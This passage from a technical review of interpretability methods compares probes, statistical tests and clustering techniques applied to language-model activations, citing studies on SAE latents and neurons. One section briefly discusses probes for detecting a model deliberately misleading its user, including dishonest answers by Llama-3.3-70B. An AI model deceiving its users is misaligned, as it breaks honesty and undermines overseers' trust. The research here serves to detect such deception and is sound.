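If a linear probe can beat a constant guess, the two groups have different means on at least one coordinate, and comparing the coordinates one at a time would reveal the difference given unlimited data. Linear probes are still useful because they need far fewer examples and can cancel noise shared across coordinates.

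The theorem concerns expected loss, and He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can still have a useful AUROC when the means are equal. For example, suppose a feature is always 0 in one group, while in the other it is −1 three times out of four and +3 otherwise. Both means are 0, yet a threshold at −0.5 is right 87.5% of the time. A logistic regression fitted to such data would return a constant.

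Two groups can also have the same mean activations overall but different means within subgroups. Belrose and colleagues used their theorem to build an eraser that makes group means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. In tests on image models, He and colleagues used it on models that read chest X-rays to erase information about whether a patient had a chest tube. Classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. An analyst who finds no overall difference might therefore check for differences within topics or languages.

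Groups with equal means call for a nonlinear probe. Quadratic discriminant analysis estimates a separate covariance for each group and, for equally common groups, assigns a case to the group *k* with the smallest value of

(x − μₖ)ᵀCₖ⁻¹(x − μₖ) + log det Cₖ

The last term corrects for how spread out the group is. For the two groups described earlier, which differ only in their correlation (+0.9 and −0.9), this rule reduces to the sign of the product of the two features. A linear probe can get the same result if the analyst adds that product as a third feature, because its mean is +0.9 in one group and −0.9 in the other. Kernel classifiers can use all squares and products of the features at once without computing each one.

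A neural probe is a small network that learns its own nonlinear features. It can represent almost any boundary, but Treder warns that complex models are more likely to overfit, especially when there are more features than examples.

### Testing whether two groups differ at all

Sometimes the analyst only needs to know whether a difference exists. The classical test for a difference in means is Hotelling's T², which Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, gives as

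T² = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × (x̄₁ − x̄₂)ᵀC⁻¹(x̄₁ − x̄₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples, x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the sample means, and C is the covariance estimated from both groups. T² is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the sample means, multiplied by a factor that depends on the sample sizes. With a single feature, T² is the square of the t-statistic. Rotating or rescaling the axes doesn't change T², and *Testing the equality of multivariate means when p>n* (2019) notes that no other test with this property is more powerful.

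T² cannot be computed when there are fewer examples than coordinates. Once the two group means are subtracted, 400 activations vary in at most 398 directions. In the other 3,698 directions of a 4,096-dimensional space, the estimated variance is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. With slightly more examples than coordinates, T² can be computed, but the test is weak because many of the estimated variances are far too small.

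Bai and Saranadasa's 1996 test avoids the problem by leaving out the covariance. It takes the squared distance between the sample means and subtracts the amount expected from sampling noise. In the earlier example of 4,096 independent coordinates with 200 examples per group, a difference of δ = 0.05 puts this statistic about 11 standard deviations above its expected value when the groups don't differ. A difference-of-means probe is wrong 24% of the time on the same data, so showing that two groups differ can be far easier than classifying their members. Coordinates with large variances can dominate the test because it uses raw distances.

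To detect differences other than in the means, an analyst can use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between the groups in the average value of any function from a chosen class of smooth functions. In practice, the analyst picks a kernel *k*, which measures the similarity of two activations, and computes

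MMD² = average *k*(x, x′) + average *k*(y, y′) − 2 × average *k*(x, y)

Here x and x′ come from one group, and y and y′ from the other. The result is large when members of the same group are more similar to each other than to members of the other group. If the kernel is the product xᵀy, MMD² is the squared distance between the group means. With a Gaussian kernel, which falls off smoothly with distance, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough data it would detect the groups that differ only in their correlations. But *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) reports experiments in which the test's power falls as coordinates are added while the number of examples stays fixed.

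A trained classifier can also test whether two groups differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label the examples by group and randomly split them into training and test sets. They train a classifier on the training set and compare its accuracy on the test set with chance. If the groups don't differ, the accuracy on *m* test examples roughly follows a bell curve centered on 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*m*). With 200 test examples, an accuracy above about 56% is significant at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is 60%, the test will detect the difference about 89% of the time.

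Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried this test on papers from a machine-learning conference, with a small neural network as the classifier. The test detected the difference every time for all five pairs of topics, and it almost never reported a difference between two samples from the same topic.

The main drawback is that some data must be set aside for testing, which *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives as a reason to avoid the method on small samples. In the example with δ = 0.05, a probe trained on half of the 400 examples has about 70% accuracy on the other half, which is 5.7 standard deviations above chance. This is convincing, but only half as far from chance as the result of the direct test of means. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, 2016) argues that testing by classification has no fundamental information bottleneck, which is compatible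 with a moderate loss of sensitivity like this one.

### Finding groups without labels

PCA subtracts the overall mean and finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to it, and so on. In the original two-streak example, the first component runs along the streaks and contains no information about the colours, but the second separates them, so it is worth looking at several components. PCA fails for the groups with opposite correlations, because the correlations cancel in the pooled data and every direction has the same variance.

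The k-means method looks for *K* centroids that minimise the total squared distance from each activation to its nearest centroid:

sum over i of minₖ ‖xᵢ − μₖ‖²

The usual k-means algorithm starts from *K* initial centroids, often randomly chosen activations. It assigns each activation to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its cluster, and repeats until nothing changes. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between activations and their centroids, so the algorithm always stops, but it may stop at a poor solution. Analysts usually run it from several starting points and keep the result with the smallest total.

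The boundary between two k-means clusters is always flat and halfway between their centroids. If two groups have the same mean, placing a centroid at each group's mean puts both centroids in the same spot, with no boundary between them. Moving the centroids apart lowers the total squared distance from points to their nearest centroid, but the new boundary cuts through both groups. The groups with opposite correlations form an X, and any straight line through the middle leaves half of each group on each side. With *K* = 4, k-means would probably find the four arms of the X, but the analyst would still have to work out that opposite arms belong to the same group.

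A Gaussian mixture can handle this case because each of its clusters has its own covariance. It models the density of the data as a weighted sum of *K* bell-shaped components:

p(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, C₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, C_K)

The weights π sum to 1, and N is the density of a normal distribution with the given mean and covariance. The aim is to maximise the likelihood of the data, usually with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The first step computes the probability that each activation came from each component:

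rᵢₖ = πₖN(xᵢ; μₖ, Cₖ) / p(xᵢ)

The second step uses these probabilities as weights to recompute every component's share, mean and covariance, and the algorithm repeats both steps until the likelihood stops rising. If all the components have equal shares and the same round covariance, each activation goes to the component with the nearest mean, as in k-means.

This flexibility requires a lot of data. Feng notes that the covariance update becomes singular when a component has no more members than there are coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, every component would need more than 4,096 activations. Analysts can instead restrict each covariance to a few directions, as *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) does with mixtures of factor analysers.

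Hierarchical clustering, the tree-building method that the NETtalk researchers used, merges the closest clusters first, so the result depends on how the analyst defines the distance between clusters. Using the distance between the two clusters' closest members lets clusters follow long, thin shapes such as the streaks, but a few stray points can cause two separate groups to merge. Using the average distance between members favours compact clusters. The algorithm never undoes a merge, so early mistakes remain in the tree.

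Density-based clustering identifies crowded regions. Its best-known form, DBSCAN, labels a point a core point if enough others lie within a set radius. It joins core points that lie within this radius of each other into clusters, adds their other neighbours, and labels the rest as noise. It can find clusters of any shape, and the analyst doesn't have to choose how many there are.

Both methods usually rely on distances between individual points, which carry little information in high dimensions. With 4,096 independent coordinates and δ = 0.1, two members of the same group are typically 90.5 apart and two members of different groups 90.7, but individual distances vary by about 1. A point's nearest neighbours are therefore almost as likely to come from the other group as from its own. scikit-learn's *Clustering* suggests running PCA before k-means to reduce this problem, which can also help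 here.

### Preparing the data and scoring the clusters

Centring means subtracting the overall mean from every activation. It leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but affects cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two activations from the origin. If all activations share a component three times as long as the part that varies, the cosine between almost any two will be about 0.9. After centring, the cosine depends only on the part that varies.

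Scaling matters for every method based on Euclidean distance. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1, that coordinate contributes 71% of the average squared distance. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation prevents this, but also gives pure-noise coordinates as much influence as the rest. Dividing by the full covariance is riskier without labels, because the pooled covariance includes the difference between the groups. Every direction then has the same variance, so PCA can't distinguish between them. For probes, Treder recommends estimating such steps from the training data alone, so that information about the test examples doesn't affect the result.

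The number of clusters, *K*, is harder to choose. In k-means, the total squared distance from activations to their centroids tends to fall as *K* rises and reaches zero when every activation has its own centroid, so analysts can't choose *K* just by minimising this total. They often pick the *K* at which it stops falling steeply. For Gaussian mixtures, they can use a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

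If labels are available for checking, purity is the simplest score. Each cluster is given the label of its most common group, and purity is the share of examples whose own label matches their cluster's. It can be misleading when groups differ in size. In the leukaemia data described earlier, a single cluster containing every patient has a purity of 65%. Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters, and it reaches 100% when each example is its own cluster.

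The adjusted Rand index corrects for both problems. It considers every pair of examples and measures how often the clusters and the labels agree on whether the two belong together:

adjusted Rand index = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (maximum agreement − agreement expected by chance)

The adjusted Rand index is 1 when clusters match the groups perfectly and about 0 when clusters are random. If two clusters match two equal groups with 10% of the examples misplaced on each side, purity is 0.90 and the index is 0.64. Splitting each group at random into five equal clusters instead gives a purity of 1 but an index of only 0.20.

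Without labels, analysts often use the silhouette score, which measures compactness. For each example, *a* is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* is the average distance to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Silhouette scores near 1 indicate tight, well-separated clusters, but a wrong grouping can score higher than the correct one. On the two streaks, the correct grouping scores roughly 0.1, while the k-means cut across the middle scores about 0.5. The correct groups can also score close to zero when they are easy to tell apart. In the example with 4,096 coordinates and δ = 0.1, they score only about 0.0025, even though the best linear rule misclassifies one case in 1,500. A low score therefore doesn't show that groups are absent, and a high score doesn't replace a significance test.

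### The methods compared

| Method | Labels needed | Difference detected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | Means | Ignores correlated noise |
| LDA and Mahalanobis distance | Yes | Means, relative to the noise | Needs many examples to estimate the covariance |
| Logistic regression | Yes | Means | Overfits without a penalty on the weights |
| Quadratic probe | Yes | Means and covariances | Needs a separate covariance for each group |
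| Neural probe | Yes | Almost any | Needs many examples and overfits easily |
| Hotelling's T² | Yes | Means | Fails with fewer examples than coordinates |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | Yes | Any, given enough data | Loses power in high dimensions |
| Classifier compared with chance | Yes | Any that the classifier can learn | Uses up examples for testing |
| PCA | No | Means, if they differ enough | Larger unrelated variation can hide the groups |
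| k-means | No | Means of compact, round groups | Cuts through long groups and groups that share a centre |
| Hierarchical clustering | No | Nested groups | Can't undo early merges |
| Gaussian mixture | No | Means and covariances | Covariance estimates fail in small clusters |
| Density-based clustering | No | Dense regions of any shape | Distances carry little information in high dimensions |

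## Do probes that combine features find categories that single neurons or latents miss?

Combining features adds little if a language model already has a dedicated neuron or SAE latent for the category. To check for one, researchers train probes on one feature, a few features and the whole activation, using the same labelled examples, and compare the scores. The whole-activation probe usually scores highest, but for many categories the margin is small, and some of the larger gaps arise because the analyst looked at the wrong feature.

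### Probes limited to k features

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses at most *k* features. As in the contrastive method for finding latents, the analyst picks the *k* features with the largest gaps between the group means, then fits a logistic regression to them. Testing every possible set would guarantee the best choice, but there are nearly 10 quadrillion ways to choose five features from 4,096. Ranking features individually is faster, but it can miss a feature that has no gap of its own and would help only by cancelling noise in the others.

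In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied k-sparse probes for more than 100 categories to the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found single neurons that are active almost only in text in a particular language or code in a particular programming language. One neuron, for example, is active on the word "return" only when the surrounding code is in Go.

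The researchers also tested 21 compound words, such as "social security", that mean something different from their separate words. Many single neurons distinguished a compound almost perfectly from other phrases that shared one of its words, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding together the activations of three "social security" neurons distinguished the compound from these phrases too, because each neuron responds to a mostly different set of them. Testing only against phrases with a shared word would have suggested that one neuron was enough.

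If a probe improves as *k* grows, the category may be spread over neurons with mixed meanings like these, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that it may instead be a union of narrower categories or an intersection of broader ones. As an example of a union, suppose a data set contains equal numbers of footballers, swimmers and boxers, and three neurons are each active for one sport and zero otherwise. Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Each neuron alone has an AUROC of 0.67 for "athlete", while the sum of the three has an AUROC of 1. As an example of an intersection, a model could represent "living female soccer player" with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer, and none of them alone would identify the group well.

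### From one latent to the whole activation

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made the comparison on 113 binary classification data sets. The tasks range from detecting the phrase "living room" to judging whether a headline made the front page. The researchers recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations after layer 20, at the last token of each text, and trained probes on up to 1,024 examples per task.

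Their SAE probes were k-sparse probes that used 16 or 128 latents from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. They compared these with five methods that use the whole activation: logistic regression, PCA followed by logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

On almost every data set, the SAE probes' AUROC rose with *k*, usually smoothly. How much there was to gain depended on the task:

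| Task | Best single latent | Logistic regression on the whole activation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence contains "living room" | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Text message is spam | 0.907 | 0.999 |
| Headline dates from the Trump presidency | 0.812 | 0.987 |

The phrase has its own latent, but the date of a headline has to be worked out from many clues, such as names and events. The best single latent for the date responds to dates and percentages in political text. A probe with 128 latents from a different SAE reached 0.964 on the headlines, closing most of the gap between the best single latent and the whole activation. However, a low score for a single latent doesn't prove that combining features would help. On one set of true and false commonsense statements, logistic regression on the whole activation reached only 0.695.

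Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help a simulated analyst who tries several methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation data. When SAE probes were among the options, the analyst chose one on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no average gain when examples were few, classes were unequal or labels were wrong. The main results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B.

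An earlier study reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value over all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes beat a last-token baseline on 19.6% of 60 data sets, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. But when the baselines could also combine tokens, the 19.6% fell to 8.7%.

These experiments show that probes on a selection of latents rarely beat probes on the whole activation. They don't measure exactly how much combining features contributes, because the SAE probes also lose any information the SAE fails to capture.

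In one case, a single latent did better than probes that combine features. In CoLA, a data set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text but often didn't match the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer contradicted 25% of the labels. On these disputed sentences, the latent matched the majority answer more often than a 128-latent probe did, and that probe did much better than logistic regression on the whole activation. A likely reason is that a probe with thousands of weights can learn the mistakes in its labels.

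Single latents can also score well on a category without detecting it reliably. When the researchers translated the "living room" test sentences into French, the AUROC of the best latent fell from 0.99 to 0.64 because it doesn't respond to the French phrase. Another latent scored about 0.99 on three different news-topic tasks, apparently because it tracks text length.

Researchers still use such scores to compare dictionaries. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) used the top one or five latents on the same 113 tasks to check a new method for learning dictionaries. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs whose core components kept their random starting values did about as well on single-latent probing as fully trained ones. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a category by chance.

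### A spread-out category or the wrong latent?

A single latent can score poorly for at least two reasons. The category may be spread over many features, or the analyst may have missed a good latent. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that can distinguish these explanations. It took 500 concepts from the automatic descriptions of SAE latents, such as "references to debugging processes and tools", and used a language model to write texts with and without each concept. Each concept had 144 training texts and about 72 test texts, including difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense.

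One detector was the latent whose description had supplied the concept. Another was the latent that best separated the training texts. A third, the difference of means, used the same texts to fit a new direction.

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, later added a detector from a dictionary built by clustering. This method divides activations into regions without labels, and a text's score is the greatest similarity between any of its tokens and the average direction of one region. As with the best latent, labels served only to choose the region, in this case from 5,796 candidates. The scores below are for Gemma-2-2B after layer 20:

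| Detector | Use of the labels | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Latent paired with the concept | None | 0.755 |
| Best single latent | To choose the latent | 0.911 |
| Word counts, without the model's activations | To fit weights | 0.931 |
| Best single region | To choose the region | 0.937 |
| Difference of means | To fit a direction | 0.946 |

The paired latent scores 0.191 lower than the difference of means, and choosing a better latent closes 0.156 of that gap, or about four fifths. Averaged over the four combinations of model and layer that Wu and colleagues tested, choosing a better latent closes about nine tenths of the gap. Most of the gap therefore comes from using the wrong latent, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to the automatic descriptions. The remaining 0.035 may not come from spreading either, since Rumbelow's regions reduce it to 0.009.

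AxBench probably makes single features look better than they would on other categories. Every concept began as the description of a single latent, and word counts alone reach 0.931, so few of the concepts can require much understanding of the text. An SAE computes a latent's strength from a weighted sum of all the coordinates, so the best latent is in effect a ready-made linear probe. The AxBench results show that one of 16,384 such probes is often nearly as good as a fitted one, but not that a single coordinate would be.

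In other cases, the activations contain information that the SAE has not gathered into one usable latent. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a model trained on physics data rather than text. A linear probe on its 256-dimensional activations predicted the model's error in reconstructing a particle's direction (AUROC 0.925), but no single SAE latent passed the study's validation tests for this property.

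The number of latents needed to detect a category also depends on the type of SAE. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested 15 concepts in images and Yelp reviews. In SAEs that keep every positive latent, 13 of the 15 concepts were easiest to detect with several latents together. But for 12 of the 15, the best detector overall was a single latent from a Top-K SAE, which keeps only the strongest few latents for each input. Because of this selection, whether one latent is active already depends on the strength of the others. SAE training can also split a category among narrower latents, or let one of these absorb some of the cases that a broader latent should cover.

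The usual selection rule can pick the wrong latent. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) point out that latents have different scales, so a latent with large activations that separates the groups poorly can show a larger gap than one with small activations that separates them well. They cite Kantamneni and colleagues as reporting that correcting for scale helps when *k* is below 32 but matters little for larger *k*.

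An analyst with labels can avoid most of these problems by fitting a direction. *Position* (2025) accepts that simple methods are better at detecting known concepts and argues that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown ones.

### The case for reading neurons directly

Much of this research assumes that neurons are too mixed in meaning to be useful individually. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a singular or plural verb, as in "The parents are". Their method finds a circuit, a small set of units that preserves the model's behaviour when all other units stay at their average values. About 200 neurons preserved it almost completely, about the same number as with SAE latents. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons together,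 and circuits made from those outputs need about 100 times as many units.

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so 200 is a tiny fraction of them but still far more than one. The result fits the view that models represent many properties with fairly small groups of neurons.

Arora and colleagues also report single neurons that had a perfect AUROC of 1.000. When the model was given questions about opposites in several languages, there were such neurons for prompts in Chinese, prompts about temperature and prompts about the word "hot". The neuron for "hot" already had an automatic description that mentions the word and its variants. In another task, the model had to infer a user's gender from a stated preference, such as a love of weightlifting. One neuron had a perfect AUROC for men, and the best neuron for women had an AUROC of 0.902.

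For a language or a common word, these results agree with Gurnee and colleagues' findings, and a feature-by-feature search would have been enough. The other perfect scores are harder to interpret because the prompts follow fixed templates. The description of one neuron with a perfect score for the word "slow" mentions "más" and "più", the Spanish and Italian words for "more". This neuron would presumably respond to all kinds of comparisons in ordinary text, much as the compound-word neurons responded to unrelated phrases.

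Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tries to make readings of single neurons more trustworthy. The method covers 188 elements of the Python language, such as the `for` loop, in the code model OpenCoder-1.5B. For each element, a generator writes one set of prompts that use it and another in which the same word appears in a different role, for example inside a comment. Every neuron then gets one number:

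profile entry = (mean in its role − mean outside its role) / spread on ordinary code

An entry of 2 means that the element's role shifts the neuron's activation by twice its usual standard deviation. Dividing by the spread corrects for scale, and subtracting the second set removes any response to the word alone. Wilam repeats the procedure with newly generated prompts to measure the noise, and checks that the profile is larger than one computed from shuffled labels. Of the 188 elements, 19 failed these checks.

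The profiles also measure how concentrated a category is, by the share of the squared profile that belongs to the top 5% of neurons. This share would be 5% if all neurons responded equally, but about 28% if the entries were normally distributed noise, so interpreting the share requires a baseline. Wilam uses an untrained network with the same architecture.

"Concentrated" is a loose term here, since 5% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would be about 23,000. The profile also treats each neuron separately, so a neuron that helps only by cancelling noise in others would have an entry near zero. Calibrated profiles give a more careful way to decide which neurons respond to a category, but they don't test whether one neuron could replace a probe.

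### Training on a handful of positive examples

One reason to use a single feature instead of a probe on the whole activation is that the probe seems to need many labelled examples. This matters most for rare behaviour, such as a model deliberately misleading its user, where an analyst might have thousands of normal examples but only a few of the behaviour.

Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples to detect either spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B or dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B. They used either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. Using all the negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

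The arithmetic for independent features suggests why the extra negatives help and why their benefit is limited. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the error in its estimated gap has this variance:

1/(number of positives) + 1/(number of negatives)

With five positives and five negatives, the variance is 0.4. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is about 0.2, the same as with ten of each. More negatives would barely reduce it further, because the five positives account for nearly all of it. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates and δ = 0.1, increasing the negatives from five to 1,750 would raise the AUROC of a difference-of-means probe from 0.76 to 0.84. A single coordinate would have an AUROC of 0.53.

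Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional positive examples. Doubling the positives with generated examples raised the AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, possibly because the probes learned the style of the generated text.

Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge, so probes that detect it may not detect subtle misbehaviour. Their SAE probes used 1,024 latents, so the study doesn't show how well a single latent would detect spam with so few examples. The results still weaken the argument that probes on the whole activation can't work when positive examples are scarce.

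### Which categories need more than one feature

A single feature chosen using labels is usually enough to detect a category defined by a particular word, phrase or language. A probe on the whole activation improves AUROC by at most a few hundredths for such categories. The chosen feature may still be narrower than the category, as the English-only "living room" latent was, so it needs testing on examples that differ from those used to choose it.

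A probe needs to combine a few features when a category is a union of narrower ones, such as athletes in different sports, or a combination of several properties. It also needs to do so when every relevant neuron responds to other things too, as with the phrase "social security".

Probes on the whole activation have the clearest advantage over single neurons or latents when a category depends on many different clues, as with spam or the date of a headline. A hundred or so latents may capture most of the same information, but choosing them requires labels, and a probe trained on the whole activation with those labels will usually be at least as accurate.

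## What does clustering the activations of modern models find?

Clustering needs no labels, unlike the probes in the last section, which all needed them at least to choose a feature. It could therefore in principle find groups nobody thought to look for. When researchers cluster activations from ordinary text, they mostly get groups of tokens that share a word, a part of speech or a topic. Clustering can also show what training has changed in a model. But it is a poor way to find a property that always occurs alongside a stronger one.

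*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) cites earlier clustering work from 2022 by Dalvi and colleagues, who found 1,000 clusters in the activations of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, and labelled 183 of them. Recent studies use larger models and far more activations.

### Recursive k-means

Recursive k-means applies k-means to all the activations, then applies it again within each cluster. One researcher tried it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using about 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The first 512 tokens of each document gave nearly 25 million activations after layer 20. The researcher took a random sample of one million, subtracted the overall mean and scaled them to the same length, so that only their directions mattered. K-means divided them into 64 clusters, and five rounds of splitting every cluster in two produced 2,048.

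Several of the first 64 clusters had an obvious theme, such as verbs, adjectives, place names or biomedical terms. The noun cluster split into physical things and social or abstract ones. The physical nouns then split into objects and spaces, and the social or abstract nouns into concepts and groups, somewhat like the branches of Elman's tree. Other splits made less sense, such as the split of the verb cluster, which put forms of "to be" on both sides. The finest level had separate clusters for "in" after a verb, "in" in medical text and "in" at the start of a sentence.

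The researcher then tested whether the clusters were coherent. In each trial, a judge model received two sets of 20 short passages, each with one token marked. One set came from a single cluster and the other from 20 different clusters. The judge picked the single-cluster set about 97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When SAE latents replaced the clusters, it was right about 79% of the time.

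These two percentages aren't comparable, as the researcher acknowledges. Each set contained the 20 best examples, but they were chosen from about 161,000 candidates for each of the 64 clusters and only about 39 for each of the SAE's 65,536 latents. So the cluster examples were the top 0.01%, while the SAE examples were roughly the top half and included many weak activations. Weak activations of a latent are often hard to interpret even when the strong ones have a clear theme.

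The 97% is also easier to reach than it might seem, because a cluster containing only the word "in" would pass this test, and an analyst could produce that cluster by sorting tokens alphabetically, without a model. The test covers only the examples closest to each centroid, so it provides little information about the rest of the cluster or about similar tokens outside it.

### Regions with their own directions of variation

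K-means describes each cluster by its centroid alone, which ignores how the members differ from one another. Shafran and colleagues describe each region of activation space by a centroid and a few directions in which its members vary. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, assumes that each activation arises in three steps. First, chance selects a region *k*, with some regions more likely than others. Next, ten numbers drawn from standard bell curves determine how far the activation moves from the centroid along each of the region's ten directions. Finally, every coordinate receives a little independent noise:

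x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the centroid, the columns of Wₖ are the ten directions (called loadings), z holds the ten random numbers and ε is the noise. The covariance within the region is then

Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ contains the noise variance of each coordinate and is the same for all regions.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations each, from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. With 32,000 regions, the average region has only about 3,100 activations. That is too few to estimate a full covariance for Llama's 4,096 coordinates, but using ten loadings per region makes the fit possible because they have only about 41,000 parameters. They used k-means to choose the starting centroids, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to make the observed activations as likely as possible.

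Some regions are narrow and others broad. One narrow region in Llama is centred on the word "National", and its loadings separate uses of the word, such as in the names of sports leagues and in those of government bodies. A broad region covers film genres, with loadings that distinguish, for example, fantasy from detective stories. A language model labelled a sample of regions based on their most typical passages, and the researchers checked its labels against those of graduate students. As the number of regions grew, Gemma's regions became mostly narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 regions.

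The researchers also labelled individual loadings as semantic or syntactic, but these labels need more caution. Rotating the ten loadings within the space they span leaves the covariance unchanged, so the data provide no basis for choosing one set of axes over another. Shafran and colleagues point out that only the space as a whole is meaningful. A loading that seems to track punctuation might become a mixture of punctuation and topic after an equally valid rotation.

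Regions with related themes often lie near each other. A judge model compared the themes of 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures with those of each region's three nearest neighbours. It judged that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour, 36% with at least two and 20% with all three. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise belonged to a larger neighbourhood of emotions.

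On average, a neighbour shared the region's theme 39% of the time. If every neighbour independently had that same chance of matching, 23% of regions would have no match and 6% would have three. The actual matches are more concentrated. Some themes cover a whole neighbourhood, while 39% of regions have no matching neighbour. The study gives no figure for randomly chosen pairs of regions, which would show how readily the judge finds a common theme.

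An analyst who uses only one region will miss part of any concept that covers several. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) used single regions to steer models towards concepts with many members, such as animals. On Gemma-3-1B, this worked better than SAE latents or a single direction fitted to labelled examples, but less well than methods that fitted several directions around the concept's average activation. Results varied between models.

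Shafran and colleagues report that their regions are much easier to interpret than SAE latents. They split activations into parts with each method and weighted each part by its length. On average, 96% of the weighted total was interpretable for the mixtures and 29% for the SAEs. Much of this difference may come from how they judged the parts. A mixture gives two parts to assess, the centroid and the offset from it, and graduate students judged the offset by comparing nearby and distant examples. For an SAE, a language model checked whether the automatic description of each active latent fitted the passage. The AxBench results suggest that these descriptions are often poor even when the SAE has a good latent for the concept.

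### Regions built around real activations

Rumbelow's exemplar partitioning is simpler than either method because it doesn't estimate any parameters by optimisation. It subtracts a fixed centre from every activation and scales the result to length 1. The analyst then chooses a distance threshold, set as a percentile of the pairwise distances in a sample of activations. At the 10th percentile, for instance, two activations count as close if they are closer than 90% of pairs.

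The first activation becomes an exemplar, the fixed reference point of a region. Each later activation joins the region of its nearest exemplar if the distance between them is within the threshold. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region. The process stops when a whole batch, typically 16,384 activations, adds no exemplars. The number of regions therefore depends on the data and on how fine a threshold the analyst chooses. After layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a threshold at the 10th percentile gave 203 regions, and one at the 1st percentile gave 20,295.

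Exemplars stay fixed because when Rumbelow instead used the running mean of each region as its reference point, some means drifted towards the overall mean and their regions absorbed most of the data. A fixed exemplar also comes from a known piece of text, so an analyst can run the same text through another model and see which of that model's regions it falls in.

The drawback is that the regions depend on which activations come first. Rumbelow built the partition five times with the text in different orders, then paired up similar regions and compared their average directions. Large, tight regions were the most reproducible. Rumbelow ranks regions by

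D = log₁₀(*nc*²)

where *n* is the number of members and *c* measures how closely they agree in direction, with 1 for perfect agreement. In the top fifth of regions by this score, the average cosine between matched regions was about 0.8, and in the bottom fifth it was about 0.6. An analyst can therefore set aside the less reliable regions after building the partition just once.

The best single region for each AxBench concept reached an average AUROC of 0.937, using about a thousandth of the tokens needed to train an SAE. The AUROC fell to 0.832 when Rumbelow measured similarity to a region's exemplar instead of its average direction. Both methods score a token by how close it is to a direction, even if the token belongs to another region. A high AUROC therefore shows that the region's direction is useful for detecting the concept, but not that all the concept's examples fall inside the region.

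In another test, Rumbelow calculated the fraction of each text's tokens in each region and trained linear classifiers on these fractions to predict properties such as a person's profession, the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story. Probes on the average activation were right 95.9% of the time. With 20,295 regions, the classifiers reached 90.5% of the probes' accuracy, so they were right about 87% of the time and their error rate was roughly three times as high. With 203 regions, accuracy was 78.6%.

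Clusters and SAE latents only partly overlap. Rumbelow compared the tokens that score highest on each region's direction with those that activate each latent most strongly. At the 10th percentile, about one region in five closely matched a latent. At the 1st percentile, only about one in ten did, but more of the latents matched a region because there were many more regions. Low overlap doesn't show which method is missing something, because the same concept can correspond to one region and several latents, or to several regions and one latent.

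### How training and prompting change the groups

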